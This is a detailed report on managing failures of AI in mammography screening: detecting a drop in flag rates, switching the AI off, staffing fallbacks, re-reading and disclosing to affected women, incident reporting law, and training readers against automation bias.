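Her report alone is weak evidence that anything has broken. The software leaves about 15% of cancers unflagged even when it works normally. In 30 working days one machine produces about 3,000 examinations, 18 of them with cancer, so the software will normally leave two or three of those cancers unflagged. Across the whole programme it misses a cancer about every two days, so switching it off after each miss would make it unusable.

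The monitoring lead can make four checks the same day:

1. Did the software receive the complete images?
2. Does it give the stored examination the same score again? If not, someone has changed the version or the settings.
3. How many examinations has it flagged on this machine since the last change to either?
4. Have readers found other unflagged cancers since that date?

In this case the score is the same, but an engineer upgraded the X-ray machine 30 working days ago and nobody told the monitoring lead. In the last 10 days the AI has flagged 30 of the machine's 1,000 examinations, or 3% instead of the usual 8.5%. That is six standard errors below the usual rate, so chance can't explain it. The drop didn't trigger a warning on the daily chart because the lower limit for 100 examinations a day is about 0.1%, and a fall from eight or nine flags to three stays above that.

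If the flag rate had been normal, the service would have recorded a single miss, told the maker and kept the AI running.

### Switching the AI off

*Managing safety incidents in NHS screening programmes* sets out England's procedure. A national working group wrote it in 2014 and 2015, before services used this kind of AI. When equipment or an IT system fails, the service must immediately tell the regional screening quality assurance team and the local public health team that oversees screening. The service then has three working days to establish the facts, and the two teams have two more working days to classify the problem and agree what to do.

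A service shouldn't wait five days to protect the women it is screening. Suspending screening requires national discussion, but returning to human reading is a much smaller step. The guidance doesn't specify who can make that decision for an AI system, so a service would do well to authorise its lead radiologist in advance to switch the AI off the same day.

Acting quickly is worth the extra work. If the fault has halved the software's sensitivity on this machine, and a lone reader finds 39% of unmarked cancers, as in the Nottingham experiment, the programme is missing about one extra cancer every six working days. Giving every woman on that machine two human readers adds about 90 readings a day, which takes less than two hours at 50 an hour.

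Waiting is easier to justify when the AI flags too many women. Two people still read those examinations, so the immediate result is extra work and perhaps unnecessary recalls. A service could reasonably spend a day confirming the cause, unless the consensus group can no longer keep up.

Once a service stops using the AI in screening, it should keep the AI analysing images with the results hidden from readers, so that investigators can study the fault. It should also save the logs, version numbers and original scores before the maker changes anything.

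### Who reads instead

Switching off the AI on one machine is easy, but if all five machines are affected, the programme has a staffing problem. In the MASAI trial, AI cut the number of readings by 44.2%. A programme with that reduction does about 558 readings for every 1,000 it used to do, so without the AI it must do about 1.8 times its current number.

For the imaginary programme, that means 442 extra readings a day, or nearly nine hours of work, not counting any extra consensus meetings. The table shows the readers' options if overtime lets them do 20% more than now, or 670 readings a day.

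| Fallback | Readings needed a day | Result with 670 available |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every woman | 1,000 | 165 women a day join a queue |
| One reader for every woman | 500 | No queue, but about five fewer cancers found for every 60 present |
| One reader at once, the second later | 1,000 | Suspicious examinations go ahead, and women with a normal first reading wait |
| Two readers for one affected machine, AI on the other four | 646 | No queue |

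With full double reading, the wait grows by about half a day for each day the AI is off. After four weeks the wait is two weeks, which uses up all the time in which women in England should receive their results. The queue then holds about 3,300 examinations, and clearing it takes more than six further weeks of overtime once the AI is back on.

Single reading avoids the queue, but it would find an estimated five fewer cancers among the 60 women with cancer whom this programme screens every four weeks. This estimate is based on the European Commission's comparison of double and single reading. A cancer missed by a single reader may go undetected until the next screening round, two or three years later, so waiting a few weeks for double reading is probably less harmful.

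The third option divides the delay more sensibly. On the same European figures, the first reader finds about nine in ten of the cancers that two readers would find, and those women can go straight to consensus. Everyone else waits longer, because readers can do only 170 of the 500 second readings needed each day. After little more than a week of the stoppage, the wait for a normal result exceeds two weeks. A programme could use this option for a short stoppage and invite fewer women if the stoppage lasts, though restricting screening is also a decision for the quality assurance and commissioning bodies.

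Reserve readers are hard to keep once AI has taken over much of the reading. Without AI, the programme needs 250,000 readings over 250 working days, enough for 62 readers to meet the English minimum of 4,000 a year. AI cuts this to 139,500, enough for about 35 readers. If the others leave, the service can't bring them back in a week. It could share readers with neighbouring services, but a faulty update might affect several of them at once. Public Health England (2021) warned that a problem in one screening service may also be present in another. Reserve readers should therefore include some from services that use a different product or no AI.

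A staff shortage is also a poor reason to leave a doubtful system running. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* notes that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or too few to supervise the output.

### Finding and re-reading the affected examinations

Under the English guidance, the incident team should first define who was at risk, then identify those people and keep their details in a secure database. Here the group is the roughly 3,000 women X-rayed on the machine between its upgrade and the switch-off. Two people have already read each of the 90 or so flagged examinations, but only one person read each of the other 2,900, in some cases after seeing a misleadingly low score.

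If the fault halved the software's sensitivity, it failed to flag seven or eight cancers that it would normally have flagged, and the lone readers probably missed four or five of them. Rereading all 2,900 examinations would take one person about 58 hours.

The team can start with the examinations most likely to need a second reader. If the software still ranks the images correctly, as Mia did in Grampian, a corrected threshold will pick out about 165 examinations that should have gone to a second reader. Two people can read those without AI in less than seven hours.

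The case for re-reading the other 2,700 or so examinations is less clear. Each has had one human reading, which is what the programme normally gives an unflagged examination, but their unflagged status depends on corrected scores from a product that has just failed. Re-reading a random sample of 500 wouldn't settle the question, because it would probably contain no more than one missed cancer. For one machine, certainty about the size of the problem justifies the remaining 55 hours of reading. For all five machines, the reading would take about 275 hours during a staff shortage, and the team would need evidence that the ranking had failed before asking for that.

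Re-reading can also do harm. Readers who know they are looking for missed cancers will flag more healthy women, so the team should mix the affected examinations with ordinary ones. If the readers still recalled 2% of the 2,900 women, 58 would come back for tests and more than 50 of them would be healthy.

### Reviewing a missed cancer without hindsight

Each missed cancer also needs its own review. A reviewer who knows that a woman has cancer, and in which breast, will look harder at a faint shadow than the original reader, who had 100 examinations to get through. The shadow will then seem more obvious to the reviewer than it was to the original reader.

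The AI output can also bias the review of a missed cancer. If the software marked the cancer, the reader appears to have ignored a clear warning, even though most flags are false alarms and the reader didn't know that this one was correct. If the software marked nothing, a reviewer may excuse the reader too easily or decide that the software caused the miss, although readers also miss cancers without AI.

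A review is fairer when the readers don't know the outcome. The service can mix the examination in with 100 ordinary ones and ask several readers to interpret them all without knowing why. Ten readers would need about 20 hours in total, so it makes sense to review several missed cancers in one batch. The reviewers should see the diagnosis and the AI output only afterwards.

*Duty of candour*, the 2020 guidance for NHS screening in England, accepts that screening misses some cancers even when everyone works to standard. Under the guidance, something has gone wrong if staff did not follow the process, the programme was outside national standards, or most staff would not have made the same error of interpretation.

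When a reader using AI misses a cancer, whether the miss looks substandard may depend on whether the comparison readers also see the AI's output. Suppose the AI left a cancer unmarked, and detection rates for it matched the averages from the Nottingham experiment. Most readers would find the cancer without the software, but most would miss it with the software, so the original reader's miss would look substandard only when compared with unaided readers. A service should therefore test both conditions. If readers find the cancer only when the AI is hidden, the way the programme uses the software needs attention more than the individual reader does.

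OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2023-3*, a summary of European guidance on device incidents, similarly advises against closing a case as "user error" before examining the display and foreseeable ways of using it. Trusting an image that the AI left unmarked is one such use.

### Telling the women

In the imaginary incident, the service put an upgraded machine back into use without testing the AI on it. This was a process failure, so the service has a legal duty of candour to any woman the failure seriously or moderately harmed. Staff must tell her what happened and what they are still investigating, apologise in person and confirm the apology in writing.

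The duty doesn't apply to women who came to no harm, though the service may choose to tell them. Writing to all 2,900 on the first day would frighten many women about results that are nearly all correct. Saying nothing would leave a woman who has since noticed a lump relying on a negative result. If re-reading takes only a few days, the incident team can finish it, contact the women who need tests, and then write to the others with a definite result. If it will take months, the team should write to the women earlier and tell them which symptoms need attention.

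The guidance recommends that women hear about the failure through the clinicians who would normally contact them, and that the team brief those clinicians first. It also suggests testing the letters on people who know nothing about screening.

Ireland's cervical screening programme, CervicalCheck, is a non-AI precedent for look-back and disclosure. The programme re-examined the earlier smear tests of women who had developed cervical cancer, and the reviewers disagreed with the original result for more than 200 of them. Most of these women learned of the reviews only after a patient, Vicky Phelan, went to court in 2018. Gabriel Scally's official inquiry that year criticised how the programme had handled disclosure. Some disagreement was inevitable because no one reads smears perfectly, but the programme had reviewed the tests without a reliable way of telling the women the results. A screening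 service should decide how it will disclose results before it starts reviewing past examinations.

Some missed cancers will be found after the re-reading. English guidance recommends telling any woman diagnosed after a negative screen that the programme reviews earlier results and that she can ask about hers at any time. She may decline, and her clinicians should tell her that they will revisit her decision a year after diagnosis.

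### Reporting the failure

A missed cancer may also be a reportable device incident. The service that uses the AI and the company that makes it have different duties.

| | Screening service | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Device law encourages reports, and national law may require them. The AI Act adds duties from August 2028 | Serious incidents within 15 days, deaths and unexpected serious deterioration within 10, serious public health threats within 2 |
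| UK | In England, immediate notice to the screening quality assurance and public health teams | Adverse incidents and significant upward trends, to the device regulator |
| US | Deaths to the FDA and the maker, serious injuries to the maker, within 10 working days | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

*Medical Devices*, from the Croatian regulator HALMED, lists the 15-day and two-day limits for EU manufacturers. The US duties come from the federal device reporting rules, 21 CFR Part 803, which cover hospitals and outpatient diagnostic centres but exempt doctors' offices.

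From 2 August 2028, the EU's AI Act will require a service to stop using a medical AI system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and to inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For medical devices, the Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, so reporting a missed cancer remains a matter for device law. This division may change again, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

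The Act also requires services to keep the AI's logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Six months is far too short for screening, because an interval cancer may appear nearly three years after a screen in England.

In the UK, MHRA's *Guidance for manufacturers on reporting adverse incidents involving software* covers harm that results indirectly from a wrong output. Its examples of potentially reportable incidents include an AI tool for identifying normal X-rays that misses an abnormality and delays a diagnosis. A single miss can be hard to classify, because a product sold as finding 85% of cancers is performing as specified when it misses one in seven. Manufacturers must therefore also report a significant rise in the number or severity of incidents. They can detect such a rise only if services tell them about individual misses.

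The English screening guidance, *Managing safety incidents in NHS screening programmes*, is partly out of date. According to its publication page, a new national framework has replaced the one the guidance refers to, but services should still send the guidance's assessment form to the quality assurance team. The national system for recording safety events has also changed and is now Learn from Patient Safety Events, as NHS England's *Patient safety event data quarterly publication* shows.

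### What the incident records can show

The threshold failures described earlier, in Grampian, Derby, London and Switzerland, were all found in retrospective studies or silent runs, in which the AI could not affect anyone's care, so they offer no experience of tracing and informing women after a failure.

US records contain more reports from ordinary use. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site, summarises a study of reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning. Mammography accounted for 69% of the reports, and most described near misses. The reports don't include how often hospitals used each device, so they don't show that mammography AI is the most dangerous kind. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* describes another study, in which 60 of 950 AI devices of all types had been recalled by November 2024, with 182 recalls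 in total.

Both counts probably omit the failures that matter most in screening. Staff notice when software crashes or marks the wrong breast, and can report it that day. A cancer that both the software and the reader missed may be diagnosed at a different hospital, where staff have no reason to report a device failure unless someone retrieves the original AI output. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that few cancers were missed.

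### Switching the AI back on

A growing queue will put pressure on the service to restart early. It should agree the conditions before the maker delivers a repair:

1. The maker and the service know the cause and can reproduce it. A return to normal flag rates without an explanation is not enough.
2. The repaired system flags the cancers that the re-reading found, and still finds those in the service's fixed set of local cases.
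3. It has run silently on new images from the affected machine. Five days would give 500 examinations, enough to distinguish the usual flag rate of 8.5% from the faulty 3%, but not to measure how many cancers it misses.
4. Readers know what went wrong, when it started and what has changed.

If the team can't find the cause, the AI should stay off on that machine, even if it works well on the other four. The lead radiologist can decide to restart it, but is also responsible for the backlog, so the quality assurance team should advise first. Under English guidance, that team already advises on when suspended screening can safely resume. For the first few weeks after the restart, a second person could still read a share of the unflagged examinations from the repaired machine.

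The service normally has 60 days from declaring a safety incident to draft its report and 80 working days to issue the final version. The body that commissions the screening then closes the incident, after taking advice from quality assurance. Most of the interval cancers among the affected women will appear after that. The service should mark all 3,000 records so that a later diagnosis prompts a review, and reopen the incident if more cancers appear than it expected from the re-reading.

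## Designing the training and testing whether it works

Staff other than readers also affect how well the AI works, and they need different training. In the hypothetical incident, nobody told the monitoring lead about the X-ray machine's upgrade, and a course for readers would not have prevented the resulting delay.

### Who needs to learn what, and when

The table shows one workable division of the training. It is a suggestion, not a published standard.

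| Staff | Before first use | After an update or repair | Refresher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | What the installed version analyses, what its scores mean locally, and practice with its errors | Examples of cancers that gained or lost a flag | Another practice session, and some reading without AI |
| Radiographers who take the X-rays | Which views and machines the AI accepts, and how to record lumps and scars | Whom to tell about work on a machine | Recent examples of images the AI could not analyse |
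| Consensus chairs | How often flags raised only by the AI turn out to be cancer | The new flag rate and its effect on the number of discussions | Flags the group dismissed in women who later had a cancer diagnosis |
| Programme managers and monitoring leads | Thresholds, monitoring limits and who may switch the AI off | How to compare the old version with the new one | A rehearsal of switching the AI off |

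Readers need new training after an update because their experience with the old version can mislead them. The two Transpara versions compared in Norway classified one cancer in eight differently, so a reader's knowledge of which cancers the old version tended to miss would be partly out of date after the update. Readers could review twenty examinations whose flags have changed, which would take less than half an hour.

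Consensus chairs need figures from real screening. In Stockholm, for example, 1% of the flags raised only by the AI led to a cancer diagnosis. A chair who has seen only the maker's test results might lose confidence in the software after a month with a normal number of false alarms.

### What the published proposals include

Pesapane proposes nine competencies for radiology residents and points out that none is about finding the cancer. The right-hand column below adds a way for a service to check each one.

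| Competency | How a service could check it |
|---|---|
| Read the images before opening the AI output | The viewing software has saved a score from before the output appeared |
| Ask about the training data | The reader knows which populations and X-ray machines the maker used |
| Distinguish a score from a probability | The reader can say how many local examinations with the top score contain cancer |
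| Treat a heatmap as showing where, not why | The reader rejects false marks in a practice session |
| Record disagreements with the AI | The log has a one-line reason for each |
| Notice when reading speeds up | The reader's own estimate matches the recorded reading times |
| Expect performance to vary between places and to drift | The reader knows the date of the last update and whom to tell about odd results |
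| Disagree with the AI openly in meetings | The consensus record includes the reader's reasoning |
| Explain the AI's role to a patient | A colleague playing the patient understands the answer |

Readers need the service's help with two of these competencies. Pesapane says a year of recorded disagreements will show where the software fails in a department. But a log of disagreements can't include cancers that both the reader and the software missed, so the service must add interval cancers later. He also asks readers to notice when they are reading faster, but warns that they can't notice their own automation bias. Recorded reading times are a better guide than the reader's impression.

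In *Are the Pilots Onboard?*, Shafique, Chaudhry and Towbin (2023) want radiologists to maintain their own diagnostic skill so that they can work when the algorithm fails, a point missing from Pesapane's list. They also want training to suit every level of expertise.

Expertise also affects how much a reader gains from the AI. Pesapane describes a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, in which AI support raised the cancer detection rate of general radiologists towards that of breast specialists. A course that simply made general radiologists distrust the software would lose some of that gain.

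### How much machine-learning theory clinicians need

Pesapane would not explain convolutional networks (the kind of neural network that much image-analysis software uses) to residents. Shafique and colleagues want radiologists to learn about algorithms, their inputs and outputs, and how they may fail.

The best argument for teaching some theory is that no course can list every failure in advance. A reader who knows that developers trained the network on images from particular machines can predict that a new machine might change the scores, even if the instructor never mentioned that machine. A reader who has only memorised a list of known faults will have more trouble with a new fault.

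However, teaching theory takes time away from practice, and much of it doesn't help at the workstation. A reader can't inspect the network's internal settings, and knowing how many layers it has won't help her decide about a faint distortion. In the Grampian study, a chart of the software's recall rate for each machine would have revealed that the rate had tripled, but understanding neural networks would not have.

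Course designers can decide most of what to include by asking whether a fact would change what someone does. If the installed version ignores earlier images, the reader should compare them with the current ones herself before acting on a high score, so the course should cover this. It can usually leave out the method the developers used to adjust the network's settings. A monitoring lead needs more statistics than a reader does, particularly on how much a flag rate varies by chance, but doesn't need to know how to build a network.

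### Whether training reduces automation bias

Knowing about automation bias might not protect anyone from it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of experiments, concludes that the bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. Even if training can't prevent the bias entirely, it could still make the resulting errors less common.

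Some evidence that training can work comes from an experiment with a simulated spacecraft. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey asked 24 engineering students to supervise the spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students first spent four hours learning to find faults by themselves. On another day they trained with the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail and told them to cross-check it.

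The aid worked perfectly during this training for half of the students. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards how many faults they had detected. All the students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

Eighty per cent of the students who had only received the warning overlooked that tenth fault, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The groups were tiny, probably eight students out of ten against two out of 11, but the difference was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01).

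The practice did not help with a different kind of error. At the end of the test, the aid raised an alarm but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had experienced missed alarms checked the system more when the aid raised no alarm, but the experience had not made them check its diagnoses.

The same laboratory also tried the opposite exercise, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Bahner and colleagues reported that these participants later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only received a warning. When the aid reported no fault, however, they checked no more than the warned group. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) report in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that 21% of participants still followed a wrong diagnosis in the full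 2008 report of that work by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey.

This suggests that a training session for screening needs both false marks and cancers the AI missed, because practice at rejecting false marks won't teach readers to search an unmarked image, or vice versa. The comparison is limited because the students were new to their task and took the test on the same day as the training. A radiologist may have years of habits to change, and the effect would have to last for months.

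More checking won't prevent every error either. Among the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 20% had looked at all the information that contradicted it. Manzey and colleagues suggest that some people discount such evidence and others look at it without taking it in. A reader who sees a cancer but dismisses it after a low AI score needs practice in keeping a justified suspicion, which being told to search for longer won't provide.

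In the same 2012 experiments, failures of an aid affected people more strongly than good experience with it. A few planted errors might therefore counteract the trust built by a long run of correct output, but they might also make a reader too suspicious. This is a reason to measure both over-reliance and excessive suspicion.

#### Physicians who had taken a course

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025) in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians, even though all of them had received training in AI literacy.

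This shows that completing such a course doesn't guarantee protection. The course may still have helped, because the trial included only trained physicians and so couldn't compare them with untrained ones. Reasoning about a diagnosis with a language model also differs from searching an image. Even so, the result gives screening services a reason to test what their readers do after training instead of counting who attended.

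#### Physicians who received feedback

Practice might also fail if people don't learn from the results. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

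The classification was unrelated to how well the treatment worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with treatment and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled highly sensitive. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the treatment's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct answer was 50 for both.

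The physicians' decisions helped hide the error. At those treatment rates, a typical physician would have seen about 19 recoveries among the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 14 among the other 30. The label would have looked right unless the physician compared only the treated patients in the two groups.

Screening readers face a similar problem. If they rarely recall women whom the AI has not flagged, they will find few cancers among those women, and the AI will seem to have been right.

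In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received the treatment, so it had no effect. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. Both groups recovered at the same rate this time, so the difference in recovery rates in the first experiment can't fully explain the physicians' mistake.

Vinas and colleagues caution against applying these results directly to clinical work. The physicians had no prior knowledge of the disease or of how well the AI had been tested, so it was not unreasonable for them to rely on its label at first. They also had to work out for themselves that the label was wrong, whereas clinicians in a practice session can get feedback after every case. The experiments are a good reason to give that feedback explicitly and to add up the results at the end.

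In the first experiment, the physicians' general attitudes to AI did not predict how often they gave the treatment, and neither did their beliefs about how reliable this system was. A questionnaire asking readers whether they feel more critical of AI after a course would therefore be a poor test of the course.

### A practice session with planted errors

None of the experiments above trained mammography readers, so the session below is a proposal that a service would need to test. It uses 80 examinations with known outcomes from the service's archive. The installed AI has analysed all of them, and the organiser has chosen 20 that it got wrong.

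Real AI errors are better for training than invented ones because they resemble those a reader will meet at work. The missed cancers should include some that other readers have found without knowing the diagnosis, because a reader learns only that screening has limits from a cancer nobody can see. The false marks should include marks on old scars and harmless calcifications, shown with earlier images where the service has them.

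A large programme can find enough cases on its own. The hypothetical programme screens 125,000 women a year, and its AI leaves about 110 cancers unflagged. A service that screens 10,000 women a year would have only about nine such cancers, so it would have to share cases with other services that use the same software.

The reader works through each examination in the order recommended for ordinary reading:

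1. She reads the images with the AI output hidden and saves a score for each breast.
2. The AI output appears, and she decides whether the examination should go forward for possible recall.
3. The screen shows the outcome, the location of any cancer and whether the AI was right.
4. If she changed her mind, the screen also shows whether the change was an improvement.

The session takes two hours at about 90 seconds per examination. The organiser should tell readers that the AI will make errors of both kinds, but not how many. The table gives invented results for two readers.

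| Examinations | Number | Correct decisions by reader A | Correct decisions by reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, AI marked it | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| No cancer, AI marked nothing | 44 | 44 | 43 |
| Cancer, AI missed it | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| No cancer, AI marked something | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| All | 80 | 64 (80%) | 64 (80%) |

The two readers have the same overall accuracy but need different help. Reader A was right in all 60 examinations where the AI was right, but in only four of the 20 where the AI was wrong. Reader B was right in 53 of the 60 (88%) and in 11 of the 20 (55%).

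Reader B's 88% looks reassuring only because most of those examinations were of healthy women and had no AI marks. B rejected six of the 16 cancers that the AI had marked correctly. A service should therefore keep all four counts separate and record how many correct first opinions each reader dropped after seeing the AI's output.

Reader B would miss far more cancers than Reader A if each read alone in the imaginary programme, even though A seems more dangerous for following the AI so closely. The AI flags 51 of the programme's 60 cancers. At the rates in the table, A would miss about seven cancers, all of them unflagged, while B would miss about 24, including 19 that the AI had flagged. By relying less on the AI, B would find two or three more of the nine unflagged cancers than A.

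Training that rewards readers only for catching the AI's mistakes could make a reader like A behave like B. Training B to copy the AI would not be the remedy either, because A would send forward 636 healthy women per 10,000 on false marks, more than twice as many as the whole programme recalls. B needs to look again at marks before dismissing them, while A needs to search unmarked images and find reasons to reject harmless marks.

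Overall accuracy is even less useful in real screening. Across 10,000 women, missing all nine unflagged cancers instead of finding them lowers a reader's accuracy by only 0.09 percentage points.

One session's results are also too uncertain to judge an individual. A reader who finds five of ten missed cancers might have a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%. The organiser can use the first session to discuss particular mistakes, but should wait for several sessions before deciding that someone has a persistent problem.

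The session might also leave readers too suspicious of unmarked examinations when they return to work, because about one in five in this set contains cancer, far more than in the programme. A set with realistic proportions would need about 10,000 examinations to include nine missed cancers, which is more than two years' reading at the English minimum. The organiser should therefore finish the session by showing readers the real proportions.

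Two sessions a year for 35 readers would take 140 hours in total. At 50 examinations an hour, they could read 7,000 examinations in that time, about 5% of the imaginary programme's yearly total. That is a lot of reading time to give up for an untested method, so a service might begin with one session and check whether it helps.

### Testing the session itself

A fair test would randomly assign readers to the practice session or to a lecture on automation bias plus 80 archive examinations in which the AI is right, so that both groups do the same amount of extra reading. Comparing readers before and after the session would not be enough, because they might improve from having read more difficult cases, or find more cancers only because they have started recalling more women.

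A month later, everyone would read a new set of cases with AI, including 20 cancers that the software had missed. If readers in the lecture group found 39% of these cancers, as in the Nottingham experiment, and those in the practice group found 55%, about 15 readers in each group would give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate assumes that decisions by the same reader are only weakly correlated (0.05). A stronger correlation would require more readers.

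The researchers should also count how many cancers readers reject after the AI has correctly marked them, and how many healthy women readers refer for further assessment. If the practice group finds more of the cancers the AI missed but refers twice as many healthy women, the session has made readers more cautious but no better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Repeating the test after six months would show whether the benefit lasts and how often a refresher is worthwhile.

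Many services have fewer than thirty readers, so several services would have to take part. If they used different AI products, each reader would need to practise on errors from the product their service uses, and the researchers would have to balance the products between the groups.

### Keeping the ability to read without AI

A programme that switches off a faulty AI needs people who can still read images well without it. The main warning that AI might weaken this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Its usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

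*Augmentation or erosion?* cites a 2025 study in which this rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%, in examinations done without AI after doctors began using it routinely.

The study compared periods before and after AI was introduced, so it can't prove that AI caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors might have kept their skill but concentrated less once they were used to having help. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats before-and-after comparisons as a source of hypotheses and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

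The same review describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate in colonoscopy, from 40.4% to 54.8% in a trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in one of 1,058. A possible loss of unaided skill is therefore a weak argument for avoiding AI altogether. The loss would matter when the software is off, and perhaps also when it misses something and the doctor has to find it alone.

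People may lose more skill when the AI takes over more of the work. In one of the 2012 experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students used aids with different degrees of automation. Students had difficulty returning to manual work after using the most automated aid, which carried out the repair once they approved it. The screening equivalent would be a programme in which nobody reads the low-scoring examinations, so readers would lose practice with normal images and with the cancers hidden among them.

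Readers may also lose skill because they read less. If the imaginary programme kept all 62 of its readers after introducing AI, each would do about 2,250 readings a year, well below the English minimum. A programme that wants to keep reserve readers will have to find them more images to read.

Practice without AI is a sensible remedy, although the colonoscopy study did not test it. Readers who save an opinion before opening the AI output already get some practice with every examination. But they know the software will check their work a few seconds later, so they may not search as they would alone. A service could also schedule one list a month in which the reader sees no AI output. Another reader could check the AI's flags afterwards, so the women on that list still benefit from the software.

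Every reader should take a test without AI before the software goes live, and similar tests at intervals afterwards, so that the service can tell whether their skill is falling. Reliably detecting a fall in unaided sensitivity from 75% to 59% would take about 50 cancers. A reader sees only about 24 a year in ordinary screening, so a test set will reveal such a fall much sooner.

### What EU law requires

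The EU's AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI to address staff training since 2 February 2025. Article 4 originally required them to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that wording, and Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) dates the change to 27 July 2026.

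Screening services and AI makers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate the system for them. They must take account of those people's knowledge, experience and training, the setting where the AI will be used, and the people it will be used on. The new text makes explicit that they don't have to guarantee any individual a specific level of literacy.

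In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the definition of AI literacy covers the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. According to the amending regulation, strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

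National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4, according to the European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy*, a page that predates the article's new wording. A service could probably satisfy the article with a well-chosen course and no test of how people read images afterwards, which is a much lower standard than a screening programme needs.

Stricter duties on human oversight come later. For AI in products such as medical devices, the Act's high-risk rules apply from 2 August 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, with the exceptions for older systems described in the previous section. Two articles matter most for training:

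- **Article 14** concerns the maker's design. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- **Article 26** concerns the organisation using the system. It must give the task of oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in doing it.

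The 2026 regulation did not rewrite Article 14 or Article 26, but it lets the Commission restrict how Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to particular high-risk systems where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. These rules could reduce the maker's duties on oversight under Article 14, but the screening service would still have to use competent, trained people under Article 26.

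Article 26 doesn't prescribe a curriculum or a pass mark, so each service must decide what "necessary" training means for its own readers. An attendance list would show only who came to the course. Results from repeated practice sessions, recorded separately for correct and incorrect AI output, would be better evidence that readers can oversee the AI.
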